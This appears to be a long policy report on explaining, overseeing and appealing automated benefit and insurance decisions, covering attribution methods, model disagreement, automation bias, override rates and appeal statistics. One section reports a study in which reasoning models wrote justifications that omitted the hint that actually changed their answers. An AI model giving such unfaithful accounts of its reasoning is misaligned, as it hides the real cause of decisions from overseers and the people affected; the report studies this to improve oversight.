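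LIME slightly alters the data in the file, records how the model's estimate changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Suppose it shows that asking for a larger loan raised the applicant's chance of approval, when she would expect the opposite. If she is right, as the proof assumes in her favor, and LIME's formula fits closely enough, then the model's estimate is wrong for someone with data close to hers, though not necessarily for her. Even if it is wrong for her, her true probability of repaying may still be below the threshold, so the refusal may be correct.

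A counterfactual helps her slightly more. If it shows that a nearly identical applicant would have been approved, and the two should be treated alike, one of the decisions must be wrong, though the mistake could be the other applicant's approval. Similar people also don't always deserve the same decision. A bank may lend to someone aged 18 and refuse someone aged 17, just as an allowance with an income limit of €1,900 goes to someone earning €1,899 but not €1,901.

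The proof doesn't cover SHAP, another popular attribution method, although Freiesleben and colleagues argue in a footnote that one variant of it would do no better. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects evidence that SHAP scores can themselves be misleading for several kinds of models. SHAP software adds to the problem because it only approximates the scores.

How much the proof matters depends on what the person wants to achieve. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* distinguishes evidence good enough to start a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision. A strange result from LIME might justify a review. Freiesleben and colleagues are sceptical even of this, since most models make errors somewhere, but a second look is a small burden compared with the harm of a wrongly refused loan. However, an organisation should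 not treat an unremarkable attribution as proof that its decision was right.

Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that should persuade a decision-maker to reverse a decision. The simplest is evidence of false data in the file. If a loan applicant can prove the true values, and the model approves her with those values, the bank could defend its refusal only by questioning its own model. The refused allowance involves this kind of mistake, since the file lists countable income as €2,060 when it is €1,880. An attribution method would accept the €2,060 and correctly attribute the refusal to income, but this would not help the applicant challenge it.

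The next kind is relevant information that the model did not use. If an AI detector flags a student's work, she can show her drafts and handwritten notes, and a sensible teacher will give them more weight than the score. The person challenging the decision has to explain why the new evidence matters, because the model cannot take it as input.

The last is disagreement among models that are equally good. Developers make many arbitrary choices when they train a model, and with different choices they would have got another one that performs just as well overall but judges some people differently. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve an applicant and 70 would refuse her, at least 30 of them must be wrong about her, whatever the right answer is. A model picked at random from the group therefore has at least a 30% chance of being wrong in her case:

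chance of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the two shares

A small sample of models tends to underestimate this figure. Repeated runs of one agent don't measure it, because every run uses the same trained model.

People would therefore need to see their data, try out other values, submit further evidence and know how much the outputs of equally good models differ in their case. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, the GDPR arguably already gives them rights to all of this. They concede that training many models is expensive and that letting people query a model could expose business secrets, but reply that an organisation unable to support a real challenge should perhaps not automate the decision.

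The obvious way for a public body to start is to show people the data behind a decision and let them add evidence, since both cost little and can expose the most ordinary mistakes. The department testing a model to pick Universal Credit claims for review would have more reason than the allowance agency to compare several models, because its model predicts something that can't be checked against a payslip.

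### When the agent writes the explanation

A language model can produce any of these explanations on request. A reader can check its legal justification against the rule and the payslip, regardless of how the model produced it. But its causal account may not describe what led to the result. Reasoning models seem to offer a better causal account because they write out intermediate steps before they answer.

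In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what changed their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at an answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its written steps mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's steps did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. In the other cases, the steps gave reasons for the answer without mentioning the hint that had apparently changed it. These explanations were longer on average than those that mentioned the hint, so an official can't assume that a detailed explanation is faithful.

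Both models date from early 2025 and the questions came from exams, so a benefits agent might do better or worse. An agency could run the same experiment on its own agent. It could add an irrelevant remark to old claims, such as that the applicant was rude on the phone, and check whether any outcomes change and whether the drafted reasons mention the remark. This would detect only influences that someone thought to test.

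These results expose a weakness in Górski's comparison with judges. If a model may cite reasons that didn't drive its answer, a justification can be legally sound and still conceal the real cause. This matters little for the allowance, because the applicant either earns more than the limit or doesn't. But it matters a lot for a hardship waiver, because "Your circumstances do not amount to exceptional hardship" could justify nearly any refusal, including one that the model would not have proposed if the applicant had a different name. She can't discover this from her letter, however well the agency writes it, because someone would have to test the agent on many similar cases to find out.

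### Checking the letter against the law

One reply to the critics is to have a program check the justification for a decision before the notice goes out. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built such a check for CalFresh, California's version of the federal food-assistance programme. When a county refuses or ends this assistance, it has to explain why in a notice, which is often the only account of the reasoning that the recipient sees.

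The method first uses OpenAI's o1 model to translate the state's eligibility rules into logical statements, each with a reference to its source. For every case, the model also translates the reasons in the notice. A solver, a program that tests whether logical and arithmetical statements can all be true together, then checks the rules, reasons, facts and outcome for contradictions. If it finds any, it reports which rules are involved.

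In one case, San Diego County ended a single person's assistance because her gross income was too high. She had earned $728.11 and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41 against a limit of $2,082. The solver found the county's explanation consistent with the rule. When the researchers changed the outcome to "eligible" and kept the explanation the same, the solver detected the contradiction and identified the income rule as its source.

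The full test used 50 cases from California's public register of appeal decisions, each in its original form and with the outcome reversed. The solver gave the expected answer 97.7% of the time, and its only mistakes concerned student status. It was less reliable at naming the right rules, scoring 0.83 for citizenship and 0.51 for income on a scale where 1 is perfect.

A reversed outcome, such as approving a claim after writing "your income is too high", is about the easiest error to catch, and few agencies make it. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla conclude that their method reveals violations even where an explanation looks reasonable to a human reader. But they created the violations in these results themselves, so the test doesn't show how often the method would find a real county's mistakes.

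The researchers note that the solver tests whether the explanation is valid, not whether the decision is right. In the allowance refusal, a letter that gave an income of €2,060 and a limit of €1,900 would pass despite the error. To catch it, the agency would have to give the solver every line of the payslip and the rule on back payments. Someone would also have to check o1's translation of the law, because if the translation left out an exclusion, every check would leave it out too.

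It seems simpler to leave the calculation to fixed code. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla mention a movement called Rules as Code, whose supporters want legislators to draft each law alongside a version that computers can execute. An agency doesn't have to wait for that. Its agent could copy each line of the payslip and propose a label for it, such as "basic pay" or "one-off back payment". A short program would then drop the excluded lines, add up the rest and compare the total with the limit.

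This would also improve the letter, because the program could print its own calculation: "Basic pay €1,880, counted. Back payment €180, not counted. Total €1,880. Limit €1,900." The text that legally justifies the decision would then largely be the same text that explains how it was reached, and the applicant wouldn't have to trust a model's description of its own reasoning. If the agent had labelled the €180 as regular pay, she would see the wrong label in the letter.

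Fixed code can't take over tasks that need judgement. An official still has to write the reasons for a decision on a hardship waiver, for example, and take responsibility for them. If a rule is wrong, fixed code also applies the error to everyone, as happened in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no language model.

Automated letters can also fail by leaving things out. The inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs found that 8,000 automated decisions or letters from the department's pension service omitted favourable findings and summarised the evidence incompletely. FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress* mentions the finding in covering a congressional hearing, where a department official said trained employees decide every disability claim.

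This result concerns the explanations, so it doesn't mean that the department wrongly refused 8,000 veterans. But if a letter omits a favourable finding, a point on which the department already agrees with the veteran, she may use her appeal to prove that point again and neglect the one that decided her claim. A solver that looks for contradictions wouldn't detect the omission, because an incomplete letter can still be consistent. The department would have to compare each letter with the findings in the file and stop any letter that leaves one out.

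### What regulation experts would add

Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, asked 14 experts on AI regulation how explaining a decision relates to contesting it. In interviews of about 90 minutes, the experts sorted 40 cards with measures such as "requesting new decisions", commented on a map of the research literature and discussed a real system. The French family benefits agency uses this system to predict fraud among 13 million households, and flags about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation. The experts advised a fictional recipient who had been flagged, as well as the agency.

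The experts distinguished descriptive explanations of how a system works from normative ones, which justify its result. *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* (Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues, 2025) found a similar distinction in the literature, where some scholars hold that only a justification fully supports a challenge. The experts also distinguished challenges in court from those outside it, and individual challenges from collective ones. Fourteen interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and the experts spoke as advisers to a recipient rather than as recipients themselves.

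Their most useful warning was that neither explaining nor contesting a decision works if the policy behind the system is flawed. The French system, for example, uses logistic regression, a simple statistical method that specialists can follow from input to result, so the agency could give each household an accurate account of its score. Yet in October 2024, civil society organisations criticised the system as discriminatory and ineffective. A household that learns how the formula raised its score still can't tell whether the agency should use that formula, or whether it flags poorer families more often than others. An organisation that collects many such explanations might be able to tell, if the agency gives them in a form that people can compare.

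## Making human sign-off a real check

An official could have caught the mistake in the invented refusal before the letter went out. He approved it after 21 seconds without opening the payslip, and the file now shows that a person checked the decision. A refusal approved this way can still count legally as solely automated, but the more practical question for an agency is what would have made him notice the €180.

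### What the official needs

He needs the original documents and enough time to read them. He also needs to know the rule and the mistakes the agent tends to make, and to have the authority to reject its proposal and no reason to fear doing so. If any of these is missing, his approval is little evidence that the refusal is right. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, likewise treats a nominal human reviewer as weak evidence unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system.

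A near miss in British social care shows why access matters. An interviewee in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the UK public sector, described a social worker who had Microsoft's Copilot summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and the interviewee thought the client might have got the wrong care plan if the social worker hadn't read it.

The penalty for refusing to sign off is often less visible than a reprimand. It can be extra work, as when the software lets a reviewer approve a decision with one click but requires a form to correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with an AI's help. They were less likely to correct its mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

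Supervision can have the same effect. The public register entry for Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefits, stresses that the caseworker has the final say. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a staff member of a civil society organisation pointed out that the entry can't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and may have to explain to quality assurance staff why they departed from Avola's recommendation. The study describes this as a way the safeguard could fail, not as something the researchers saw happen. Still, an agency that examines only disagreements with the tool makes it safer for caseworkers to agree, so it could examine a sample of approvals just as closely.

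### Seventy-two seconds a file

Suppose the allowance agency sends one official 400 of the agent's proposals a day. If he works for eight hours without a break, he has 72 seconds for each:

8 × 60 × 60 seconds ÷ 400 files = 72 seconds

An hour of breaks and phone calls reduces the time for each file to 63 seconds. In that time the official has to open the payslip, look for payments that don't count, compare the rest with the limit and read the letter. If a proper check takes four minutes, he can do 120 files a day, and the agency needs more than three officials for the caseload. At 21 seconds a file he would finish in two hours and 20 minutes, and his manager might mistake his speed for efficiency.

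Ben Green, a University of Michigan researcher who studies public algorithms, says that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" (Hindi, *Green*, 2025). According to research summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people are especially prone to skip checking automated advice themselves when they have a lot to think about at once.

The agency can give the official more time for each file by sending him fewer, without hiring anyone. If the law lets the agent grant allowances alone, and the agent proposes to refuse one applicant in five, the official has 80 refusals to check and six minutes for each. However, no official would then look at the grants before they take effect.

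### How people respond to advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two resulting errors. People follow wrong advice, as the official did with the €2,060, or they miss a problem, such as a missing page of the payslip, because the system didn't flag it.

The strength of this tendency among officials doing their ordinary work is less certain than the term suggests. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine had online workers with no stake in the task make judgements such as whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker in studies where experts did something close to their real job, and these included all four that found none. The survey suggests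 that many participants had no incentive to check. This is somewhat reassuring, but an official with 72 seconds may not have much incentive to check either.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

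About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, favouring men and Germans. The rest had a "fair" AI that ignored both. The researchers told participants that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, yet they followed it as readily as the fair one.

Participants didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded an applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendation. But the advice still affected who was chosen. Professionals deciding alone favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI, which also left Italians worse off. So an agency can't assume that officials who often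 disagree with a biased agent are cancelling out its bias.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarises the experiment for the European Commission, concludes that oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first point well. It is weaker evidence about a benefits office, because the participants had to predict how a stranger would perform, whereas a benefits official can look up whether a proposal is right.

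Gaudeul and colleagues think the professionals distrusted the AI more than they deferred to it, and took its advice more often when it suited their own preferences. Researchers call this selective adherence. In earlier experiments in public administration, people didn't automatically follow a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

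Dutch police officers behaved similarly with a realistic mock system for predictive policing, in an experiment by Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), *‘Just like I thought’*. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust. Officers who judge advice this way will reject some bad recommendations, which is what sign-off is for, but they will also reject good ones that contradict their prejudices.

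Most of the evidence on language models comes from people who aren't officials. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants answered questions with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot was wrong, those who trusted chatbots more or felt more familiar with them did worse. A randomised trial mentioned in *Due Process on Hold* (2026) is closer to the allowance office because it involved benefits caseworkers. A chatbot helped them answer factual questions when it was accurate, so the agency still has to worry about inaccurate answers.

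Officials' habits can also change after a pilot ends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts Stevenson's 2018 finding that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. A test in the first month may therefore be a poor guide to how officials will use a tool in the second year.

### Article 14 and Green's objection

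Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them. The oversight must fit the system's risk, autonomy and context. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. For most remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

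The article doesn't limit caseloads or set a minimum share of errors an overseer must catch, so a provider could warn officials about automation bias on a training slide and an agency could then give them 400 files a day. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can see that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment to learn whether anyone would press it in time.

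In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found two flaws. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them, and as a result the policies legitimise faulty or controversial systems without fixing them. A vendor can answer criticism by saying that its product only advises, and the agency can say that an official decided. If the official was never likely to catch the mistake, both are using him to avoid responsibility.

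Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, before adopting one. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

People who redesign the task accept much of this criticism but think a better division of labour can answer it. *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning* (2026) describes a system in which the planner leads the work and uses the AI to support the analysis. More commonly, the AI does the task and passes exceptions to a person. Gaudeul and colleagues suggest building oversight around things only a person can judge, and telling overseers afterwards whether their decisions were correct. In the allowance example, the official would judge only whether the €180 was a one-off payment.

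Advocates of redesign are probably right that Green's first flaw isn't inevitable, because automation bias looks much weaker among experts doing their own work. But their answer depends on the agency testing the new design with its own staff, which is close to what Green asks for. Redesign also can't fix a flawed policy, because an attentive official would only apply the policy more accurately.

### Design choices and what they cost

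The official could decide each case before he sees the agent's proposal. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* finds that this reduces over-reliance, but it would also lose most of the time the agent was meant to save. If he worked through a random tenth of the 400 files this way, at four minutes each, he would have 53 seconds for each of the rest instead of 72, so the agency would have to cut the caseload too.

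An official who judges a case before seeing the agent's advice may still be prejudiced against the applicant. The Dutch officers readily accepted advice that agreed with them, so when an official and an agent agree, both may be wrong. When they disagree, a second official should decide.

A less demanding option is to make the output easy to check. The same research finds that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task alone. A paragraph on why the applicant's income is too high may only make the figure more convincing. If the official instead sees the payslip, with the two payments highlighted, next to the rule on back payments, he can check the figure in seconds. This works less well if the agent chooses what to highlight, because the official may not look at anything else. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of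 how to help people supervise an AI that is right most of the time, and calls the problem "non-trivial".

The agency could test whether the official is paying attention by adding invented applications that contain known mistakes to his queue and blocking the letters from going out. Airport security runs a similar test, using software to insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags. Four invented applications a day would take him less than five minutes at his usual pace. The agency would need many of them before judging anyone, because an official who catches only half of all errors will still catch five out of five about once in 32 attempts.

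The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's real ones. A payslip that shows €20,600 is easy to spot, so catching it is little evidence that staff would notice the €180. Staff may resent the test as a trap, particularly if managers use it to discipline people who miss errors because their caseload is impossible. It would be fairer to use the results first to set the caseload.

Random full reviews measure how often the final decision is wrong. Before the decision letters go out, a second official decides a few randomly chosen files from the original documents, without seeing the agent's proposal or the first official's decision. At half an hour each, eight files a day take four hours, or half a full-time post. A month of 20 working days yields 160 reviewed files, which would include about three errors if 2% of decisions are wrong. That sample is large enough to reveal a serious problem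 but too small to tell a 2% error rate from 3%. Applicants whose files are selected also wait longer.

### Why an override rate proves little

Agencies can more easily publish how often officials override the agent, because the case system already records it. But the same figure can describe very different offices. In each of these invented cases, the official overrides eight of 400 proposals, or 2%:

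| Situation | Wrong proposals | Wrong ones he overrides | Correct ones he overrides | Wrong decisions sent out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate agent, attentive official | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Poor agent, inattentive official | 40 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| Accurate agent, official with poor judgement | 8 | 0 | 8 | 16 |

An override rate near zero may mean that the agent is almost perfect or that the official approves everything. A high rate isn't reassuring either, because the official may be replacing correct proposals with his own mistakes.

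The agency needs the other columns to tell these cases apart. It can use full reviews to estimate how many proposals were wrong and how many wrong decisions got through, and planted errors to measure what share of mistakes the official catches. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends measuring decision time, correction rate and the severity of errors, and comparing the results with those of people working without the AI. The agency should publish the override rate alongside such figures, broken down by type of decision. A sudden fall in the override rate is still a useful warning, for instance after the caseload rises.

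Publishing how often each official overrides the AI could change what officials do. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) found that workers relied less on AI recommendations when others could see how much they relied on them. The drop was equivalent to overruling 14% of the recommendations that a comparison group had accepted. Those workers weren't officials and nobody published their rates, but an official who wants to look independent could similarly override a few correct proposals a day, harming the applicants concerned. Publishing rates for a whole office carries less of that risk.

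### When people leave the loop

Some US transport officials think this effort is misplaced for simple tasks. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which oversees trucking and bus companies, handles about 500,000 inspections a year but has around 7 million drivers to cover. It believes many fraudulent carriers escape its checks. In FedScoop's *DOT considers taking humans out of the AI loop*, Ankur Saini, a technology chief at the Department of Transportation, proposes that agents request documents from carriers and take over other low-risk tasks. For these tasks he sees no option "but for the human to get out of the loop", because otherwise people will always be the limiting factor.

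Other officials at the same conference disagreed. Melody Bell of the Department of Energy said her side of the department would never remove people from the process, and Tiffany Swygert of the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services said its work was too complex for that. But they were talking about different work, and Saini would hand over only "benign" decisions. He also acknowledged that the government has to be able to explain its decisions.

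Whether people are the limiting factor depends on how many more checks the agency wants. If an official spent five minutes approving one document request for each of the 500,000 inspections, the work would take about 21 full-time posts. One request a year for each of the 7 million drivers would take about 290. At the larger volume Saini has a point, and hurried approval of every request would add cost but little protection.

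*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes a person in the loop, who approves each decision, from one on the loop, who watches and steps in, and one over the loop, who sets goals and reviews overall results. Removing the person in the loop makes sense only if the agency moves staff into the other two roles.

It should also keep the task as low-risk as it was when someone classified it that way. Responding to a request for documents takes a carrier perhaps an hour. If a missed deadline automatically led to a suspension, the agent would in effect be taking companies off the road. The agent's permissions should therefore end at the request, and a person should decide on anything that follows. The system should also pause automatically if requests suddenly double or go mostly to one group of carriers, since no one would be approving each letter and noticing such changes.

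People who step in only when something goes wrong have to get the case early enough. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised field experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, where customer service workers supervised an AI agent that handled suitable chats. Human help preserved the quality of service when the system passed on a problem beyond the agent's ability, but it was less effective when the system passed on a customer who was already frustrated. A transport agency should therefore offer a human contact in its first letter, so that carriers can reach a person before they become frustrated with the agent.

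An agency can't simply replace the official with a second AI. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) shows that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an AI judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. The researchers also found that suppressing the influence of such claims can remove helpful corrections, so hiding the first agent's conclusion from the checker may not be a full remedy. The agency would have to test the two agents together, using errors it already knows about.

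People would still have to review a random sample in full. For 500,000 requests a year, reviewing 1% at half an hour per request would take 2,500 hours, a little more than one full-time post. If 2% of the requests were wrong, reviewers would see about 100 of the 10,000 errors and could correct the agent. The sample would miss the other 9,900 or so, so each letter also needs the phone number of someone who can withdraw the request.

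## Hearing appeals and correcting the cases nobody appealed

Officials and sample checks will miss some wrong refusals. The applicant with the back payment can appeal, and if the procedure works, she will get her allowance. Others whose payslips went through the same faulty hand-off may never appeal, and their refusals will stand unless the agency looks for them.

### From filing to remedy

The applicant should be able to appeal by phoning, giving her case number and saying, "You counted my back payment." She shouldn't have to cite the rule, and someone who only suspects a mistake should be able to appeal too, as Austria's new law allows. Some people can't find anyone to talk to. The Contrarian's opinion piece *The Algorithm Said No* describes Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter in 2022 when Texas's automated system wrongly refused them food stamps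 and other aid. He called repeatedly but never reached anyone who could explain why. Fees can also put people off. Australia's federal tribunal hears social security appeals for free, but cases in some other fields cost between A$1,121 and A$3,496 in 2024, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024).

Once she has filed an appeal, the most urgent question is how she will live until it is decided. The Contrarian recounts that in 2009 Indiana's automated system cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she missed an appointment while in hospital. Young died the day before she won her appeal.

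The US Supreme Court had addressed this danger in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). It held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, since an eligible recipient may have nothing to live on while she waits. At the hearing she can speak for herself, question witnesses against her and bring a lawyer. The person deciding must be impartial and rely only on the legal rules and the evidence presented there.

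The applicant in the example isn't receiving payments yet, so the agency has none to continue, but it could pay her provisionally or decide her appeal quickly. When someone disputes a debt, the agency could stop collecting it. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that staff neither start nor continue recovery during a dispute unless a law expressly allows it. Protecting people during appeals costs money, because some will lose and be unable to repay what they received in the meantime.

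In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court declined to require a hearing before the government ends someone's disability benefits, and set out three factors for deciding how much process is due. The first is how much the person stands to lose. The second is how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake and how much an extra safeguard would help. The third, weighed against the other two, is the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, that decisions about them rest mostly on medical reports, and that a claimant who wins receives back pay.

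Suppose the allowance agent had stopped a payment the woman was already receiving. Her loss would be severe, as in *Goldberg*, because the allowance goes to people with low incomes. The mistake concerns a single line on a payslip, so a simple safeguard would probably have caught it. The agency could send her its figures a week before the payment stops and ask whether they are right. This check would cost little, so all three factors favour it. It wouldn't replace the hearing that *Goldberg* requires for welfare, but it would make many hearings unnecessary.

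The second factor depends on the error rate, which appeal statistics measure poorly. The parties in *Mathews* gave the Court very different reversal rates because they counted different cases, and the Court doubted that bare statistics could measure whether a procedure was fair.

To prepare her case, the woman needs the log entries about her payslip. An applicant usually has to show that she qualifies, which she did by sending the payslip. The agency should then have to show how it reached €2,060. US law has had a similar rule since 1988. According to The Contrarian, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act forbids agencies from cutting off someone's benefits because of a computer match unless they first verify the match and let the person respond.

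*Goldberg* bars anyone who took part in the original decision from deciding the appeal. Article 22(3) of the GDPR is weaker on this point. For automated decisions based on a contract or on consent, it gives the person affected at least the rights to have someone at the responsible organisation intervene, to put her point of view and to contest the decision. A benefits agency will normally rely on legislation instead, which must contain suitable safeguards. In *SCHUFA*, the EU Court treated the same three rights as the minimum for those safeguards. But the person who intervenes can be a colleague of the official who approved the refusal, and the article sets no deadline.

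An independent second review may lead the first reviewers to take more care. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of US public health insurance for older and some disabled people, an insurer that upholds its own denial on appeal must automatically send the case to an outside reviewer. Two other kinds of US insurance have no such rule, and their insurers reverse fewer denials on appeal. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that a federal inspector suggested the automatic review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to look closely at cases the first time. The programmes also differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation for the difference in reversals.

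Agencies usually set a deadline for the applicant, and they need one for themselves. In the eleven months to May 2024, half of the Australian tribunal's cases about the benefits agency, Services Australia, took longer than 16 weeks. For the Department of Home Affairs, which deals with visas and citizenship, the median was 127 weeks. An applicant who goes 16 weeks without the allowance has to find nearly four months' rent some other way. If the agency misses its deadline, it should start paying provisionally, because otherwise only the applicant loses money from the delay.

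If she wins, she should get the missed payments and any charges she incurred because of the refusal. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* adds that a remedy should correct the rule as well as the outcome. For the allowance, this means changing the instruction that let the sub-agent pass on only a total. Otherwise the agency will refuse the allowance to the next person who receives a back payment.

### Whether an AI agent may hear the first appeal

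An agent could reread the payslip within minutes, which for someone without money is a real advantage over waiting 16 weeks. Administrative Law Matters' *New Paper* expresses reservations about AI in everyday administration but says tribunals may be "a uniquely favoured site for technological experimentation". Brazil already uses a system called VICTOR to sort appeals to its Supreme Court by whether they meet the constitutional threshold for a hearing, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals*. An appeal that the system sorts wrongly might never reach a judge.

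In the EU, an agent can't be the only one to hear the appeal where the person is entitled to human intervention. A second agent may also repeat the first one's mistake. If it uses the same model and sees the same case summary, it will probably count €2,060 again, and the applicant will have two wrong refusals that seem to confirm each other.

A failed first appeal can also end the matter, because many people give up. ACDIS's *Insurance denials overturned at high rates by independent review experts, analysis says* reports that independent reviewers in New York State closed 51,394 appeals against health insurers between May 2019 and December 2025 and overturned 46.7% of the denials. This was the third level of appeal, so each of those patients had already lost twice, and patients who stopped after the second loss never reached the reviewers.

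The safest arrangement is to let an agent grant a first appeal but never reject one. It could open the payslip, find a line labelled "back payment", apply the exclusion and reverse the refusal the same day. It would pass any other appeal to a person, without a recommendation that might influence them. The agent would grant some appeals wrongly, so the agency would have to check a sample of its grants, but no applicant would have an appeal rejected by a machine or have to go through an extra stage.

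### What appeals leave uncorrected

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 4,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the appeals correct 320 refusals:

4,000 × 0.10 × 0.80 = 320

The other 3,680 decisions stand, 80 because the person appealed and lost, and 3,600 because nobody appealed. The agency could truthfully report that 80% of appeals succeed, which would make the system seem to work.

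Real appeal rates for health insurance are close to this. US insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get approval before the insurer will cover a treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) finds that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials.

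| Programme | Year | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least in part | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented batch | – | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Medicare Advantage | 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
| Medicare Advantage, largest insurers | 2025 | Not reported | 67% | Unknown |
| Medicaid managed care (for people on low incomes) | 2025 | Not reported | 47% | Unknown |
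| Federal insurance marketplace | 2025 | Not reported | 43% | Unknown |
| Traditional Medicare (run by the government) | 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |

The 2025 figure of 67% leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, and KFF weighted it by enrolment, so the fall from 80.7% doesn't show that Medicare Advantage insurers became stricter on appeal. None of the figures separates denials that involved AI from the rest.

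In the invented batch every refusal is wrong, but many of the real denials were probably right. Patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed only because the doctor supplies a document that was missing the first time. The 80% reversal rate is therefore not a reliable estimate of the error rate among the roughly 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed. But if only one in ten of those was wrong, that makes around 360,000 errors, nearly as many as the about 380,000 denials that appeals reversed.

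Like an override rate, a reversal rate is hard to interpret on its own. A high one could mean that the first decisions are careless, that the forms don't list the right documents, or that only people with obvious cases bother to appeal. To find out which, the agency has to look at cases that nobody appealed.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

Traditional Medicare used to require prior authorization for only a short list of services. On 1 January 2026 the government extended the list in six states under a pilot called WISeR, which could affect about 6.4 million people. Private companies use AI to help review requests for 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain. A clinician must review every denial.

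The companies receive a share of what Medicare saves when a request doesn't lead to a paid claim, up to 20% according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026). To discourage wrong denials, a company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, but this penalty works better the more patients appeal. If appeals reversed 320 of 4,000 wrong denials, the company would still earn money on the other 3,680. Poor quality scores reduce the companies' pay by only 5–10%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records. The group calls the design an incentive to deny care.

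Records from the first three months show how hard it was to appeal. EFF found a request that went unanswered for 83 days, although companies were supposed to answer within 72 hours, so the patient had no denial to appeal. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes government letters warning four of the six companies. In February, the government learned that Zyter, the Arizona contractor, had sent no decision letters to patients or their doctors. In March, it told Virtix, the Washington contractor, that some of its letters were blank or incomplete and that its pattern of denials raised questions.

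The companies that replied blamed a rushed start. Zyter said its problems were technical and hadn't affected the clinical reviews. Innovaccer, in Ohio, had warned before the launch that its software wasn't fully ready and that the company would automatically approve every request until it was. Automatic approval defeated the purpose of the programme for a while, but it put the burden of the delay on Medicare instead of on patients in pain.

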